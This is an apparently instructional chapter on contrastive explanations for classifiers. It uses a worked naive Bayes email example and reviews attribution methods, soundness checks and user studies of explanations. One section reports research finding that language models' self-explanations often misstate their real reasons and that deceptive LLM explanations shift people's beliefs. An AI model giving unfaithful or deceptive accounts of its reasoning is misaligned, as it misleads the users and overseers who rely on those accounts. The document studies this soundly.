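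Suppose, in Alice's example, somebody adds 3 to the score of every folder each time "schedule" occurs. The classifier still files every message as before, but "schedule" now contributes 0.70 to the hockey score instead of −2.30. That is more than "team" (−0.92) or "stanley" (−1.61), so in an attribution of the hockey score alone, "schedule" would appear to be the best reason for hockey. In the difference between the hockey and baseball scores, the added 3 cancels and "schedule" still contributes −0.69.

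Nobody adds such a term on purpose, and maps of single scores often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that this is because the maps reflect what typical members of a class look like, which is different from what tells the classes apart. They trained image classifiers to vary how well the implied picture of each class fitted the data, and the maps were clearer when the fit was better.

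One remedy is to attribute the probability instead of the raw score. As *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out, two networks that behave identically around an input can have very different maps for their raw scores but the same maps for their probabilities. A probability, however, compares the fact with all the other classes at once. Its gradient makes this visible:

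gradient of ln p_fact = the sum, over every other class k, of p_k × gradient of (z_fact − z_k)

Each rival class counts in proportion to its probability. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) therefore treats an explanation of the probability as a weighted contrastive explanation. In Alice's case, the weights would be 15% for baseball and 8% for project, enough to bring "team" back into the explanation.

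*DiffGradCAM* (2025) applies the idea to heatmaps, which colour the regions of an image that matter to a prediction. It explains the difference between the two scores when there are only two classes. When there are more, it starts from the score of the class being explained and subtracts either the mean of the other scores or a weighted combination that gives the highest of them the most weight. Both versions remove whatever the classes have in common, but neither lets the user name a foil.

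### The direction that separates fact from foil

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, worked with one chosen foil. Their starting point is the last layer of a neural text classifier. By then the network has turned the text into a long list of numbers, h, and the layer holds a list of weights, w, for each class. To score a class, it multiplies each number in h by the matching weight and adds up the results. The difference between two classes then needs only one list of weights:

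z_fact − z_foil = u · h, where u = w_fact − w_foil

If h is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, u is the one direction in it along which the classifier tells the two classes apart. Moving the point at right angles to u changes both scores by the same amount. Jacovi and colleagues therefore project h onto u and discard the rest:

C(h) = (u uᵀ / uᵀ u) h

To find the features behind the contrast, they remove one feature at a time and measure the effect. They mask a word, or they strip a whole concept such as gender out of h. With p for the probabilities before the removal and q for those after it, the effect is

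δ = p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil) − q_fact / (q_fact + q_foil)

Both fractions ignore all other classes. In Alice's classifier, removing "stanley" lowers hockey's share against baseball from 0.83 to 0.33, so δ is 0.50. Removing "team" gives a δ of 0, and removing "schedule" gives −0.08, since hockey's share rises slightly without it. The projection does not affect these numbers, because δ depends only on u · h, which the projection preserves. It shows how little of h is relevant to choosing between the two classes.

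In the main trial by Jacovi and colleagues, a network predicted which of 27 professions a person had from a short biography. Gender mattered most when the network chose paralegal over attorney (δ = 0.80), followed by professor over teacher (δ = 0.23). In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men. They then masked names and pronouns in biographies that the network had classed as paralegal. The average δ was about 10.5% against attorney, 1.2% against accountant and 0.02% against composer. Someone debugging the network can see from this that it uses gender and in which choices, which an explanation of "paralegal" without a contrasting class could not have shown.

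They also looked at mistakes, with the wrong prediction as the fact and the right label as the foil. In the examples they print, the word found without any contrast usually matches the word found for one of the foils, most often the right label. They take this as a sign that a supposedly neutral explanation may contain an unstated contrast. A few examples can't establish that, but it fits the philosophers' view that why-questions have a foil even when people leave it out.

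The method examines only the last layer. If a concept affected earlier layers but left no trace in the last one, removing it from h changes nothing. The removal also erases only linear traces of a concept, so a small δ doesn't prove that the concept had no effect. The method compares against one foil at a time, which isn't a drawback for a user who has one in mind.

### From the last layer back to the words

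Language models made contrast more important, because they choose each token (a word or part of one) from tens of thousands of classes. Yin and Neubig's *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". Attribution without a foil usually picks out the word just before the gap, here "from". That word explains why a verb in "-ing" follows, but "crying" and "walking" would fit equally well. With "crying" as the foil, the contrastive method picks out "dog", and with "walking" it picks out "stop".

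They adapted three existing methods, in each case by putting the difference between two outputs where there had been one output. Let xᵢ be the list of numbers that represents input word i, and g the gradient of z_fact − z_foil with respect to xᵢ. The contrastive scores are:

- gradient norm: the sum of the absolute values in g
- gradient × input: g · xᵢ
- erasure: (z_fact − z_foil with the whole input) − (z_fact − z_foil without word i)

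The gradient norm shows how much a word matters but not which class it supports. Gradient methods estimate a word's effect, while erasure measures it directly but requires running the model again for every word. For Alice's naive Bayes classifier, erasure gives "stanley" 2.30 and "schedule" −0.69, exactly the logarithms of their ratios.

Yin and Neubig checked the methods on sentences where grammar determines which word should matter. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". On two models, the contrastive versions generally ranked such words higher than the ordinary versions did, and for most methods the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the word the model had to choose. This shows that the explanations match what a linguist would expect, but a model may have chosen the right word for another reason.

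They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to predict which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Ordinary gradient × input raised this to 64.0% and the contrastive version to 65.6%. Ordinary erasure raised it to 63.1% and contrastive erasure to 64.6%. Yin and Neubig report that the advantage of contrast is statistically significant, but it is only about 1.5 percentage points. Somebody correcting a classifier cares about the cases where the model is wrong. In this study those were half of the cases, and the students predicted only 52.25% of them correctly with either contrastive method, barely above chance.

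### What followed in 2026

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the same idea from short test sentences to failures on ordinary benchmarks, some with inputs of more than 12,000 tokens. They explain the difference between the score of the wrong token and that of a token that would have made the answer right. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts at the last layer with the same difference of weights that Jacovi and colleagues used. It then divides the score difference among the parts of the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. Unlike in naive Bayes, the shares need not add up to the original difference in the variant they chose.

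In one case, a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, was told to write an itinerary without commas but used one. The heatmap shows that the word "commas" in the instruction did not make a comma less likely, whereas in the larger Qwen3-4B it clearly did. In all four benchmarks, the most common pattern was that the model neglected a relevant word. Masking about two of the top-ranked tokens was enough, on average, to stop a model from making its error, which suggests that the heatmaps identified words that affected the output.

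The fact and the foil were hard to find, because a model's answer may go wrong gradually, or replacing any single token may not correct it. Tan and colleagues used four language models and human checkers to find the first wrong token, and accepted a foil only if substituting it led to a correct answer. About a fifth of the 926 failures passed this test, with the share ranging from 17% to 41% across benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, the researchers who read the accepted failures judged most of them understandable from the heatmap alone. Many of the failures in mathematics stayed unexplained. All the models had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small for 2026.

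For images, the successor is contrastive concept importance, from Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*. A heatmap shows where a network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. Their method first breaks the network's internal activity into ten recurring visual patterns for a class, which they call concepts. Each concept i has a direction vᵢ in the network's internal space, and sᵢ is the strength of that concept in the image. With M for z_fact − z_foil, the importance of a concept is

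CCIᵢ = sᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂M(αs)/∂sᵢ dα

The integral averages the gradient along a path from an image with none of the concepts (α = 0) to the actual one (α = 1). If only a linear layer follows, the gradient is the same all along the path and the formula shrinks to

CCIᵢ = sᵢ × (vᵢ · u)

with the same u as before. This has the form of the email calculation, in which the program multiplies the number of times a word occurs by the logarithm of its ratio. A positive result favours the fact and a negative one the foil.

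Visser and colleagues give the example of a network that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. One concept that ranked high for beagles in general contributed much less to telling the two breeds apart. Another counted strongly towards foxhound, even though it came from the beagle's set of concepts. When they split each result into its effect on the two scores, several important concepts, the network's equivalents of "team", raised both scores, so much of their effect cancelled. The network confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and more concepts clearly favoured beagle in that comparison.

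They then removed the top two concepts for 202 pairs of classes. This shifted the difference between the two scores further in the expected direction than removing random concepts did. The advantage over an ordinary, one-sided ranking was clearest for the concepts that favoured the foil. The concepts reproduce the network's activity only roughly, and Visser and colleagues advise against relying on the exact size of the scores. In another test, removing the top concepts for beagle against foxhound also changed how strongly the network detected a dog at all. A user who turned down such a concept to fix one confusion could therefore disrupt other predictions, much as Alice would by cutting the count for "team".

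The methods differ mainly in how much of the classifier they need to see and in whether they accept a foil from the user.

| Method | Access needed | Can the user choose the foil? | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios in naive Bayes | Word probabilities and folder sizes | Yes | One factor per word | Exact only if features count independently |
| Foil tree (2018) | Predictions, and items to try out | Yes | One or two rules | The tree may disagree with the classifier or omit the main cause |
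| Pertinent negatives (2018) | Responses to changed items | No | The smallest change that gives another class | May lead to a class nobody asked about |
| REASONX (2026) | A decision tree, or predictions to train one | Yes | Rules and changed items | Tabular data only, and a surrogate tree must match the classifier |
| Projection (2021) | The last layer | Yes, one at a time | The effect of each word or concept | Misses what happens in earlier layers |
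| Contrastive gradients and erasure (2022) | Gradients, or only the class scores for erasure | Yes | One score per input word | Gradients are estimates, and erasure is slow |
| Heatmap against all rivals (2025) | Gradients and internal activity | Only if there are two classes | A coloured image | Mixes the foil with every other class |
| Contrastive relevance propagation (2026) | The whole network | Yes, if one token would have put the answer right | A heatmap and a graph of the layers | Only about a fifth of the failures qualified |
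| Contrastive concept importance (2026) | Internal activity and the layers after it | Yes | A positive or negative score per concept | The concepts only approximate the network |

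## Checking that the explanation is true of the classifier

All of these methods produce plausible reasons, but Alice can't tell from reading a reason whether the classifier used it. "Stanley" convinces her because she knows about the Stanley Cup. An explanation that named "schedule" might convince her too, since hockey teams have schedules, even though the word counted against hockey. The designer therefore has to test explanations for soundness before anybody relies on them.

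### Going through the formula

Kulesza and colleagues suggest a direct test. The designer puts the explanation next to the classifier's formula and asks how accurately it states each term. If a term comes from other numbers, the user should be able to open it and see those as well. EluciDebug's display follows the naive Bayes formula closely enough to make this easy. For Stanley's message, with baseball as the foil, a version with three folders would have to show these values:

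| Term | Where the display shows it | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(c), the folder's share of all messages | Bar chart | Three equal bars |
| Pr(w \| c), compared between the two folders | Size and colour of each word | "stanley" 10 times as probable in hockey, "schedule" twice as probable in baseball, "team" equal |
| f, the word's occurrences in the message | Part of the word's size | 1 for each word |
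| F + p, the counts behind Pr(w \| c) | A note that appears when the user points at the word | "stanley": 19 + 1 in hockey, 1 + 1 in baseball |
| The combined result | Certainty at the bottom | 76% for hockey |

If Stanley had written "schedule" twice, the word's factor in favour of baseball would be 4 instead of 2, and a display that still used 2 would be unsound in that one term. The table omits Pr(d) because it doesn't affect which folder the classifier chooses.

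EluciDebug gives each word the colour of the folder in which it is more probable, but "team" is equally probable in hockey and baseball. Either colour would wrongly suggest to Alice that the word is more probable in one folder, so the program should show it in grey or leave it out.

The test requires a formula that a person can follow. A neural network's formula contains millions of numbers, too many for anyone to go through term by term. A designer could explain the network as if it were a decision tree, but Kulesza and colleagues count this as a loss of soundness because the tree is a different model. For classifiers too large to follow this way, the designer has to compare the explanation with what the classifier does.

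### Bad reasons, soundly reported

A sound explanation doesn't have to be sensible. "Stanley" is a bad reason for putting a message about baseball under hockey, and the explanation is useful to Alice because it shows her that the classifier used that reason. If the designer replaced it with a more reasonable explanation, such as "this message is about a team sport", the statement would be true, but it wouldn't be why the classifier chose hockey, and Alice wouldn't see what to correct.

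In the foil-tree trials, Van der Waa and colleagues measured these two kinds of truth separately, comparing each tree's answers with the correct labels and with the classifier's predictions. For a logistic regression on the iris data, the F1 score was 0.89 against the correct labels and 0.96 against the classifier's predictions. Only the second score measures soundness. A designer who raised the first score while lowering the second would make the explanation less true of the classifier, even though it identified flowers more accurately.

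It is easy to measure the wrong one. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, present a tool for reviewing the explanations of models that answer questions about images. Two of its scores come from earlier work by He and colleagues:

- Visual fidelity turns the explanation's claims into questions, has a second model answer them from the image, and reports the share that it confirms.
- Contrastiveness hides the possible answers in the explanation's text, then estimates how strongly the text supports each of them. The score is the predicted answer's share of the total support.

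Despite its name, the second score doesn't show why the model chose one answer over another. An explanation that described the image correctly and argued well for the answer could score perfectly on both measures, even if the model had chosen the answer for some other reason. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, agreement between an explanation and a prediction doesn't show how the model decided.

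Research on users often has the same ambiguity. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison et al., 2025), a study of bird identification, called an explanation incorrect if it didn't match the species the AI had predicted. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, and the explanation showed the three most similar images from its training data. It counted as incorrect because all three were Tennessee warblers. But if the images reflect how the model compares birds, somebody debugging it would want to see them.

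### Agreement on average, error in the case at hand

A surrogate model can match the classifier's predictions most of the time and still mislead the user. Suppose a surrogate matches Alice's classifier on 186 of her 200 messages (93%), and she wants explanations for the 20 messages the classifier misfiled. All 14 mismatches could be among those 20, since both models are more likely to go wrong on messages that are hard to classify. The surrogate would then reproduce only 6 of the 20 predictions she wants explained.

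A designer should at least check that the surrogate gives the same answer as the classifier for the item on the screen. Even then, the two models may agree for different reasons. A surrogate tree might put Stanley's message outside baseball because the message lacks the word "inning", while the classifier put it in hockey because of the word "stanley".

The explanation's text can also be wrong when the surrogate is right. Van der Waa and colleagues illustrate their method with a short dialogue about an iris that the classifier has identified as setosa. The user asks why it isn't versicolor. The program replies that for versicolor the petals should be narrower, at most 0.8 cm wide, and the sepals wider, more than 3.3 cm.

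The measurements in the iris dataset show the opposite. Setosa petals are between 0.1 and 0.6 cm wide and versicolor petals between 1.0 and 1.8 cm, so every setosa already meets the petal condition and no versicolor does. Versicolor also has narrower sepals on average, at about 2.8 cm compared with setosa's 3.4 cm.

A flower with petals 0.2 cm wide and sepals 3.5 cm wide, which is ordinary for a setosa, reveals the error. It already meets both conditions, so by the explanation it should be versicolor, but any classifier that has learned these data reasonably well will call it setosa. If the sepals are 3.0 cm wide, widening them to 3.4 cm makes the flower look even more like a typical setosa. This check requires no knowledge of irises, so a program could run it on every explanation before showing it.

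The two rules fit setosa well, so the fact and the foil seem to have changed places between the tree and the printed sentence. It isn't clear whether the software or the person preparing the example made the mistake. The fidelity scores, which ranged from 0.87 to 0.97 on the iris data, could not have revealed it in either case, because they measure how closely the tree's predictions match the classifier's and don't cover the sentences that a text template builds from the tree.

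### When a true contrast becomes a false prediction

Users can also draw a false conclusion from a sound explanation. With baseball as the foil, the program shows Alice the explanation that the message went to hockey rather than baseball because of "stanley". This is true, since the odds of hockey against baseball fall from 5 to 0.5 without the word. But she may take it to mean that without "stanley" the message would have gone to baseball. That counterfactual explanation is false because, as the previous section showed, the message would go to project, which gets 42%, against 39% for baseball and 19% for hockey.

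"Stanley" had also been raising baseball's score relative to project's, because the word is twice as probable in the baseball folder as in the project folder (0.02 against 0.01). Baseball led project by a factor of only 1.84, so it loses the lead when the factor of 2 is removed. That factor comes from a single occurrence of the word in one baseball message.

A contrast compares two classes, whereas a counterfactual depends on all of them. With only two folders, a message that left hockey could only go to baseball. With more, it could go to a third folder, so the designer has to word explanations carefully. The program can safely show "'Stanley' is the main reason why hockey beat baseball", because this compares only those two folders. "Without 'stanley', this would be in baseball" is a prediction, so the program should run the classifier on the shortened message before showing it.

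### Four checks, from cheap to expensive

The first check is to make the change stated in the explanation and run the classifier again. If the change is supposed to lead to the foil, the program checks whether the classifier now predicts the foil. If the explanation only covers why the fact beat the foil, the program should compare the scores of those two classes and ignore which class wins overall. This check takes one more prediction and catches both the iris error and the false sentence about baseball. It would also pass the foil tree's explanation about "inning", which is true but leaves out "stanley".

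Next, the program runs two tests on the features that the explanation cites. In the comprehensiveness test, it removes them, and the probability of the fact should fall if they mattered. In the sufficiency test, it keeps only those features, and the probability should stay high. For Stanley's message, removing "stanley" cuts the probability of hockey from 76% to 19%, and keeping only "stanley" raises it to 87%. Removing "team" does not change the odds of hockey over baseball, so an explanation of that contrast that relied on "team" would fail.

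Removing a word can fail to show that the classifier relied on it if other words support the same prediction. Suppose a message consists of "stanley", "goalie" and "schedule". The classifier puts it in hockey with 98% probability, and without "stanley" it still chooses hockey, with 73%. A test that compared only the chosen folders would miss the effect of "stanley". Comparing the probabilities reveals it here, but some classifiers respond fully to either of two words, so removing only one changes nothing. Removal can also produce a text unlike anything the classifier learned from, so that the prediction changes because of the gap the word left. Naive Bayes avoids this problem because it ignores missing words, but a neural network may not.

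The third check, for methods that depend on chance, is to repeat the explanation with new samples. A foil tree learns from a sample of items, so a different sample may give a different tree and a different reason. Van der Waa and colleagues repeated their measurements three times to allow for this and reported averages, which don't show whether an individual item kept the same explanation. An explanation that changes from run to run can't be a reliable guide to a fixed classifier. Repetition won't reveal an error that occurs in every run, such as software swapping fact and foil.

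The last check takes the most work. The designer applies the explanation method to a classifier whose reasons are already known and checks whether the explanations match those reasons. For example, a method with access only to the predictions of Alice's naive Bayes classifier should report "stanley" as the main reason for hockey over baseball. A foil tree that reported "inning" would pass the first check but fail this one. However, a method that works on a five-word classifier may not work on a large neural network, where features affect one another.

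*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) applies a looser version of this idea to language models. It compares a language model's explanations of text classifications with evidence from simple linear classifiers, whose word weights can be read directly. This is easier than building a language model with known reasons, but it is weaker evidence about soundness, because the linear classifier shows which words go with which label in the data, and the language model may have relied on other words.

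### When a language model explains itself

Suppose Alice let a language model sort her email and asked it why it had filed a message under hockey. It would generate a fluent answer in the same way as any other text. That answer would not be a direct record of the calculation behind the prediction, so it would need the same checks.

Nobody can compare an explanation with the classifier's true reason, because nobody knows what that reason is. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore judges explanations by whether they are consistent with the model's outward behaviour. To train models to explain themselves better, the researchers used an attribution method to find the most influential word in each text and built example explanations around that word. If the attribution method picks the wrong word, the training teaches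 the model to give the wrong reason.

The first check is the easiest to run on a language model, because the model can make the change itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to edit a text as little as possible so that their own prediction would change. The models judged the sentiment of a text or decided whether one statement follows from another. Larger models succeeded substantially more often, and size mattered more than any other factor in the study. Both families are old by late-2026 standards, so newer models may well do better. But success shows only that the model can find an edit that works, and, as with "inning", that edit needn't involve the reason for the original prediction. Kalyvas and colleagues also compared the edits with words that people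 had marked as evidence, which again measures agreement with human reasons. They conclude that users should test whether these explanations are reliable rather than assume it.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a test that changes the explanation instead of the text, adapted from Madsen and colleagues. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a question with its own explanation in front of it.
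2. The model edits the explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer. The question stays the same.
3. In a new session, the model answers the question again with the edited explanation. If it now gives the other answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

This shows that the explanation can influence the model, but it's a poor test of whether the explanation describes what influenced the model's original answer. A model whose output followed any explanation in its input would always pass. It's as if Alice told the program that the message is about baseball and, when it then answered "baseball", concluded that the reason it had given earlier for "hockey" was genuine.

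One can also ask a model for two kinds of explanation and see whether they agree. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) did this for deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. The models ranked the features that mattered to their decision and also gave changes that would reverse it. For ChatGPT-5 and especially Llama 3.1, the changes overlapped little with the features they had ranked as important. Claude 4.6 was more consistent. At the level of single tokens, the match was weak for all three models, and no phrasing of the request reliably improved it.

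That result is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the explanations were false. Alice's classifier would fail the same comparison even though both of its explanations are sound. "Stanley" is the most important word for the contrast with baseball, and adding "inning" would move the message into baseball, but the two explanations share no word. It is a more serious failure if a model's explanation gives one feature as decisive and changing that feature doesn't affect the prediction. The removal check tests for this.

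For debugging, an explanation should above all help the user predict the model's behaviour on similar items. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* reviews earlier work reporting that language models' explanations often don't do this. A program that shows such explanations to Alice should therefore treat each one as a guess about the model and run at least the first two checks on it.

### What a wrong explanation does to the person reading it

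Kulesza and colleagues report that people distrusted the least sound explanations in a 2013 study that deliberately varied soundness. But people don't always notice when an explanation is unsound. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave people correct advice on logic puzzles with misleading explanations, and found that the explanations influenced them. They call this the "XAI halo effect" (XAI is explainable AI). Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

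In the bird study, 136 people identified birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with the AI's prediction and an explanation. Half of the predictions were wrong, as were half of the explanations in each group. Some participants saw written explanations and the others saw three similar images. Among the 53 participants who knew less about birds, accuracy with the AI's help was:

| Type of explanation | Correct explanations | Incorrect explanations |
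|---|---|---|
| Written | 48.81% | 42.86% |
| Similar images | 49.33% | 36.67% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that incorrect explanations affect how well people and AI perform together, but their regression, which included the experts, showed no direct effect on joint performance. It did show that people were more likely to switch to a correct prediction when the explanation was also correct (p < 0.001), and more likely to keep their own right answer against a wrong prediction when the explanation was incorrect (p = 0.001). These effects influence performance in opposite directions, which may be why overall performance showed no clear difference.

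The second effect was strong among the experts who saw similar images. When they had identified a bird correctly and the AI then contradicted them, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the explanation didn't match the prediction, but only 29% if it did. Three consistent pictures of the wrong bird apparently made the wrong prediction more persuasive. This is a reason not to alter a debugging tool's explanations so that they always support the prediction, since a visible mismatch can alert the user to a mistake.

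In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied what people learn from wrong explanations. They asked 160 people to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. One group worked alone, another received predictions, a third received predictions with correct explanations, and a fourth received predictions with incorrect explanations. The predictions were always right. The researchers had GPT-4o write the explanations, with the incorrect ones describing features of another style. All participants then classified more buildings without help and described each style in their own words.

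| Group | Accuracy during the task | Accuracy afterwards, without help | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.83% | 51.25% | 57.20% |
| Prediction only | 87.92% | 65.42% | 62.38% |
| Correct explanation | 92.50% | 72.50% | 60.00% |
| Incorrect explanation | 86.04% | 63.33% | 54.58% |

While the AI was helping, people given incorrect explanations did significantly worse than those given correct ones (p = 0.021). The gap afterwards was larger but not statistically significant (p = 0.085), so the evidence that incorrect explanations damage later skill is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The clearest sign of harm to understanding is in the last column, where the group given incorrect explanations scored below the group shown only predictions (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests).

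Both studies measured what people learned about birds or buildings, not about the AI. An explanation counted as "incorrect" if it didn't match the predicted class, and nobody checked whether the explanations were true of the model. Participants also couldn't correct the AI, so the studies can't show how much damage somebody like Alice would do by acting on a false reason. They do suggest that she might not notice the reason was false. In the architecture study, participants could check the explanation against a description of the three styles at any time, yet average trust in the AI was 47% with incorrect explanations and 49% with correct ones.

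## Deciding how much to tell the user

An explanation can be sound and still be too long to read or too short to help. A complete explanation of Alice's classifier is short, since it covers only five words and the sizes of three folders. A classifier for a real inbox may use thousands of words, and nobody will read them all to find out why one message went to the wrong folder.

Contrast shortens the explanation, but it may leave Alice unprepared for the next mistake. The contrast with baseball, for example, left out "team". Suppose a colleague writes to her about work and uses "team" twice and "schedule" once:

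- hockey: 0.40² × 0.10 = 0.0160
- baseball: 0.40² × 0.20 = 0.0320
- project: 0.10² × 0.87 = 0.0087

The classifier gives baseball 56% and project only 15%, so the message goes to baseball. If the colleague had written "team" once instead of repeating it, the message would have gone to project. Nothing in the explanation of Stanley's message suggested to Alice that the word matters.

The usual remedy is to explain in layers, each one click below the last. In Alice's program they might be:

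1. The contrast: the message went to hockey rather than baseball because of "stanley", although "schedule" favoured baseball.
2. All the features: every word the classifier knows, how common it is in each folder, and how full the folders are.
3. The calculation: how the classifier multiplies these numbers, and how it gets them from counts and pseudo-counts.

This only works if people open the lower layers when they need them, and if the top layer doesn't mislead those who stop there.

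### The music-recommender study

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, varied soundness and completeness separately to see how each affects users. They recruited 17 people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science. Each participant listened to a playlist of up to eight songs and had printed sheets explaining why a program had chosen them. After each song, a researcher asked why the participant thought the program had recommended it.

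Each participant named five artists. The program searched about 200,000 users of the music service Last.fm for the 15 "neighbours" whose listening overlapped most with that list, and took 20 more artists from what they listened to. It then collected the 25 most popular songs by each of these 20 artists and ran all 500 through 100 decision trees, each trained on a different random selection of songs (a method called bagging). The playlist consisted of the songs that the most trees predicted the participant would like.

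The researchers varied soundness by changing which model the song sheet described. The soundest version described the 100 trees and printed a few of them. A less sound version showed a single tree trained to imitate the 100. The least sound showed a "stump", an imitation tree that tests only one feature, such as how danceable a song is. The researchers varied completeness by changing how many neighbours they showed and whether they added the program's certainty and a flow chart of the whole process. Everybody received a list of all the features the program could use.

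| Group | People | Song sheet | Neighbours shown | Certainty | Flow chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | 4 | 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | 5 | One tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | 4 | 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | 4 | Stump | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The fullest explanations produced most of the best mental models, although the researchers had expected them to overwhelm people and the medium explanations to strike the best balance. They scored each mental model by subtracting a participant's incorrect statements about the recommender from the correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Three of the four highest scores came from the group with high soundness and high completeness, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The best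 score was 8.4. The group with low soundness and high completeness had the second-best average.

The two high-completeness groups named an average of 5.5 features that the program used and 4.6 that it didn't. The other groups averaged 4.3 and 6.3. This is a little puzzling, since all the groups had the same list of features.

High soundness had drawbacks. People with the 100-tree sheet asked for more detail or expressed uncertainty more than twice as often as the others (7.0 times against 3.3). They also kept returning to that sheet and looked at the flow chart less, 0.8 times on average against 1.4 in the low-soundness group. The flow chart comparison is hard to interpret because only one of the two high-soundness groups had received a flow chart.

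Kulesza and colleagues also asked participants whether the effort would be worth it if the recommendations improved, and whether they would spend as long learning about other recommenders. They then subtracted the ratings for mental demand, effort and frustration from these answers. The resulting score was more than three times as high for the low-soundness, high-completeness group as for the medium group or the high-soundness, low-completeness group.

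By contrast, the three lowest trust scores came from the people who had seen the stump. One of them couldn't understand why the explanations kept mentioning loudness and never energy or anything else. Most participants whose explanations were high in both soundness and completeness gave high trust scores. But people didn't separate soundness from completeness when they judged an explanation. Their ratings for accuracy and coverage differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale, and those who had seen the stump even rated their explanations as slightly more accurate than complete.

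### Does completeness matter more than soundness?

The researchers conclude that it does, but the study is too small to be strong evidence. With four or five people in a group, one unusually attentive participant can shift an average a lot. They describe the study as qualitative, and it's best to read it as a source of hypotheses.

The design also lacks a group with low soundness and low completeness. Everybody in the low-soundness group had very complete explanations, while half of the people in the high-soundness groups had very incomplete ones. As soundness increased, fewer people understood how the program picked artists. That could be because the complicated song sheet distracted them, or because half of them had seen fewer neighbours and no flow chart. The missing group would have helped to distinguish between these two causes. It would also have represented the one-line explanations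 common in commercial products, which the study set out to question.

More complete explanations went with better mental models among people whose explanations were highly sound, and sounder explanations went with better mental models among people whose explanations were highly complete. So both qualities seem to help. The claim that completeness helps more depends on a less clean comparison between two groups of four people, one with more complete explanations and the other with sounder ones, so the groups differ in both qualities. The scoring may also favour completeness, because it rewards correct statements about the process and the flow chart gave people correct statements to repeat.

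Kulesza and colleagues suggest reducing soundness and keeping completeness when users find full explanations not worth their time. That might work for a playlist, but it's risky for debugging. Alice edits the reasons she sees, and if one of them is untrue of the classifier, she will edit the wrong thing. A sound but incomplete explanation gives her fewer reasons to edit, but the ones she sees are true.

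### Five kinds of information

To measure completeness, Kulesza and colleagues counted the kinds of information in an explanation, following a scheme by the researchers Brian Lim and Anind Dey. Four kinds appeared in the music study, and EluciDebug added "what if". Together they make a handy checklist for a designer, here filled in for Stanley's message:

| Kind | Question it answers | Answer for Stanley's message |
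|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What can the classifier use? | Five words and the sizes of the folders |
| Model | How does it reach a decision? | It multiplies the word probabilities by the folder's share and picks the highest result |
| Why | What led to this prediction? | "Stanley" is 10 times as probable in hockey as in baseball, and "schedule" half as probable |
| Certainty | How sure is it? | 76% for hockey |
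| What if | What would a change do? | Without "stanley", the message would go to project |

Lim and Dey also studied "why not" explanations, which address the foil directly. In the table, the answer to "why" includes the contrast with baseball.

Some kinds are more useful than others. Only two people in the music study mentioned certainty, once each. Few consulted the flow chart, but half of those who did later described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. "What if" may matter most to someone like Alice, who is about to change the classifier. In EluciDebug, the user can type a word that the classifier doesn't yet use and see how many messages contain it before adding it.

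Users can also miss information that is on the screen. Because people had neglected the separate flow chart, Kulesza and colleagues built the process, including the effect of folder size, into EluciDebug's explanation of each prediction, but most participants still couldn't answer a single question about how folder size affects predictions. So even when an explanation includes all five kinds of information, only a test with users can show whether they understood it.

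### More to read, fewer mistakes noticed

Much larger experiments give a reason to hold information back. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, in which people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. This kind of model adds up a fixed amount for each feature. Some participants used a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area), and others used one with eight. Within each group, some could see how much every feature added to the price, and the rest saw only the prediction. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the predictions they received were almost always identical.

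People who could see inside the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, which is the kind of understanding explanatory debugging is meant to produce. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version (p = 0.5), although they would have done better to follow them.

The last two apartments were chosen to test whether people would catch the model's mistakes. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom without accounting for the odd combination, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's workings corrected the price less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The result was the same in a second experiment, where prices were cut to a tenth to match the rest of the country.

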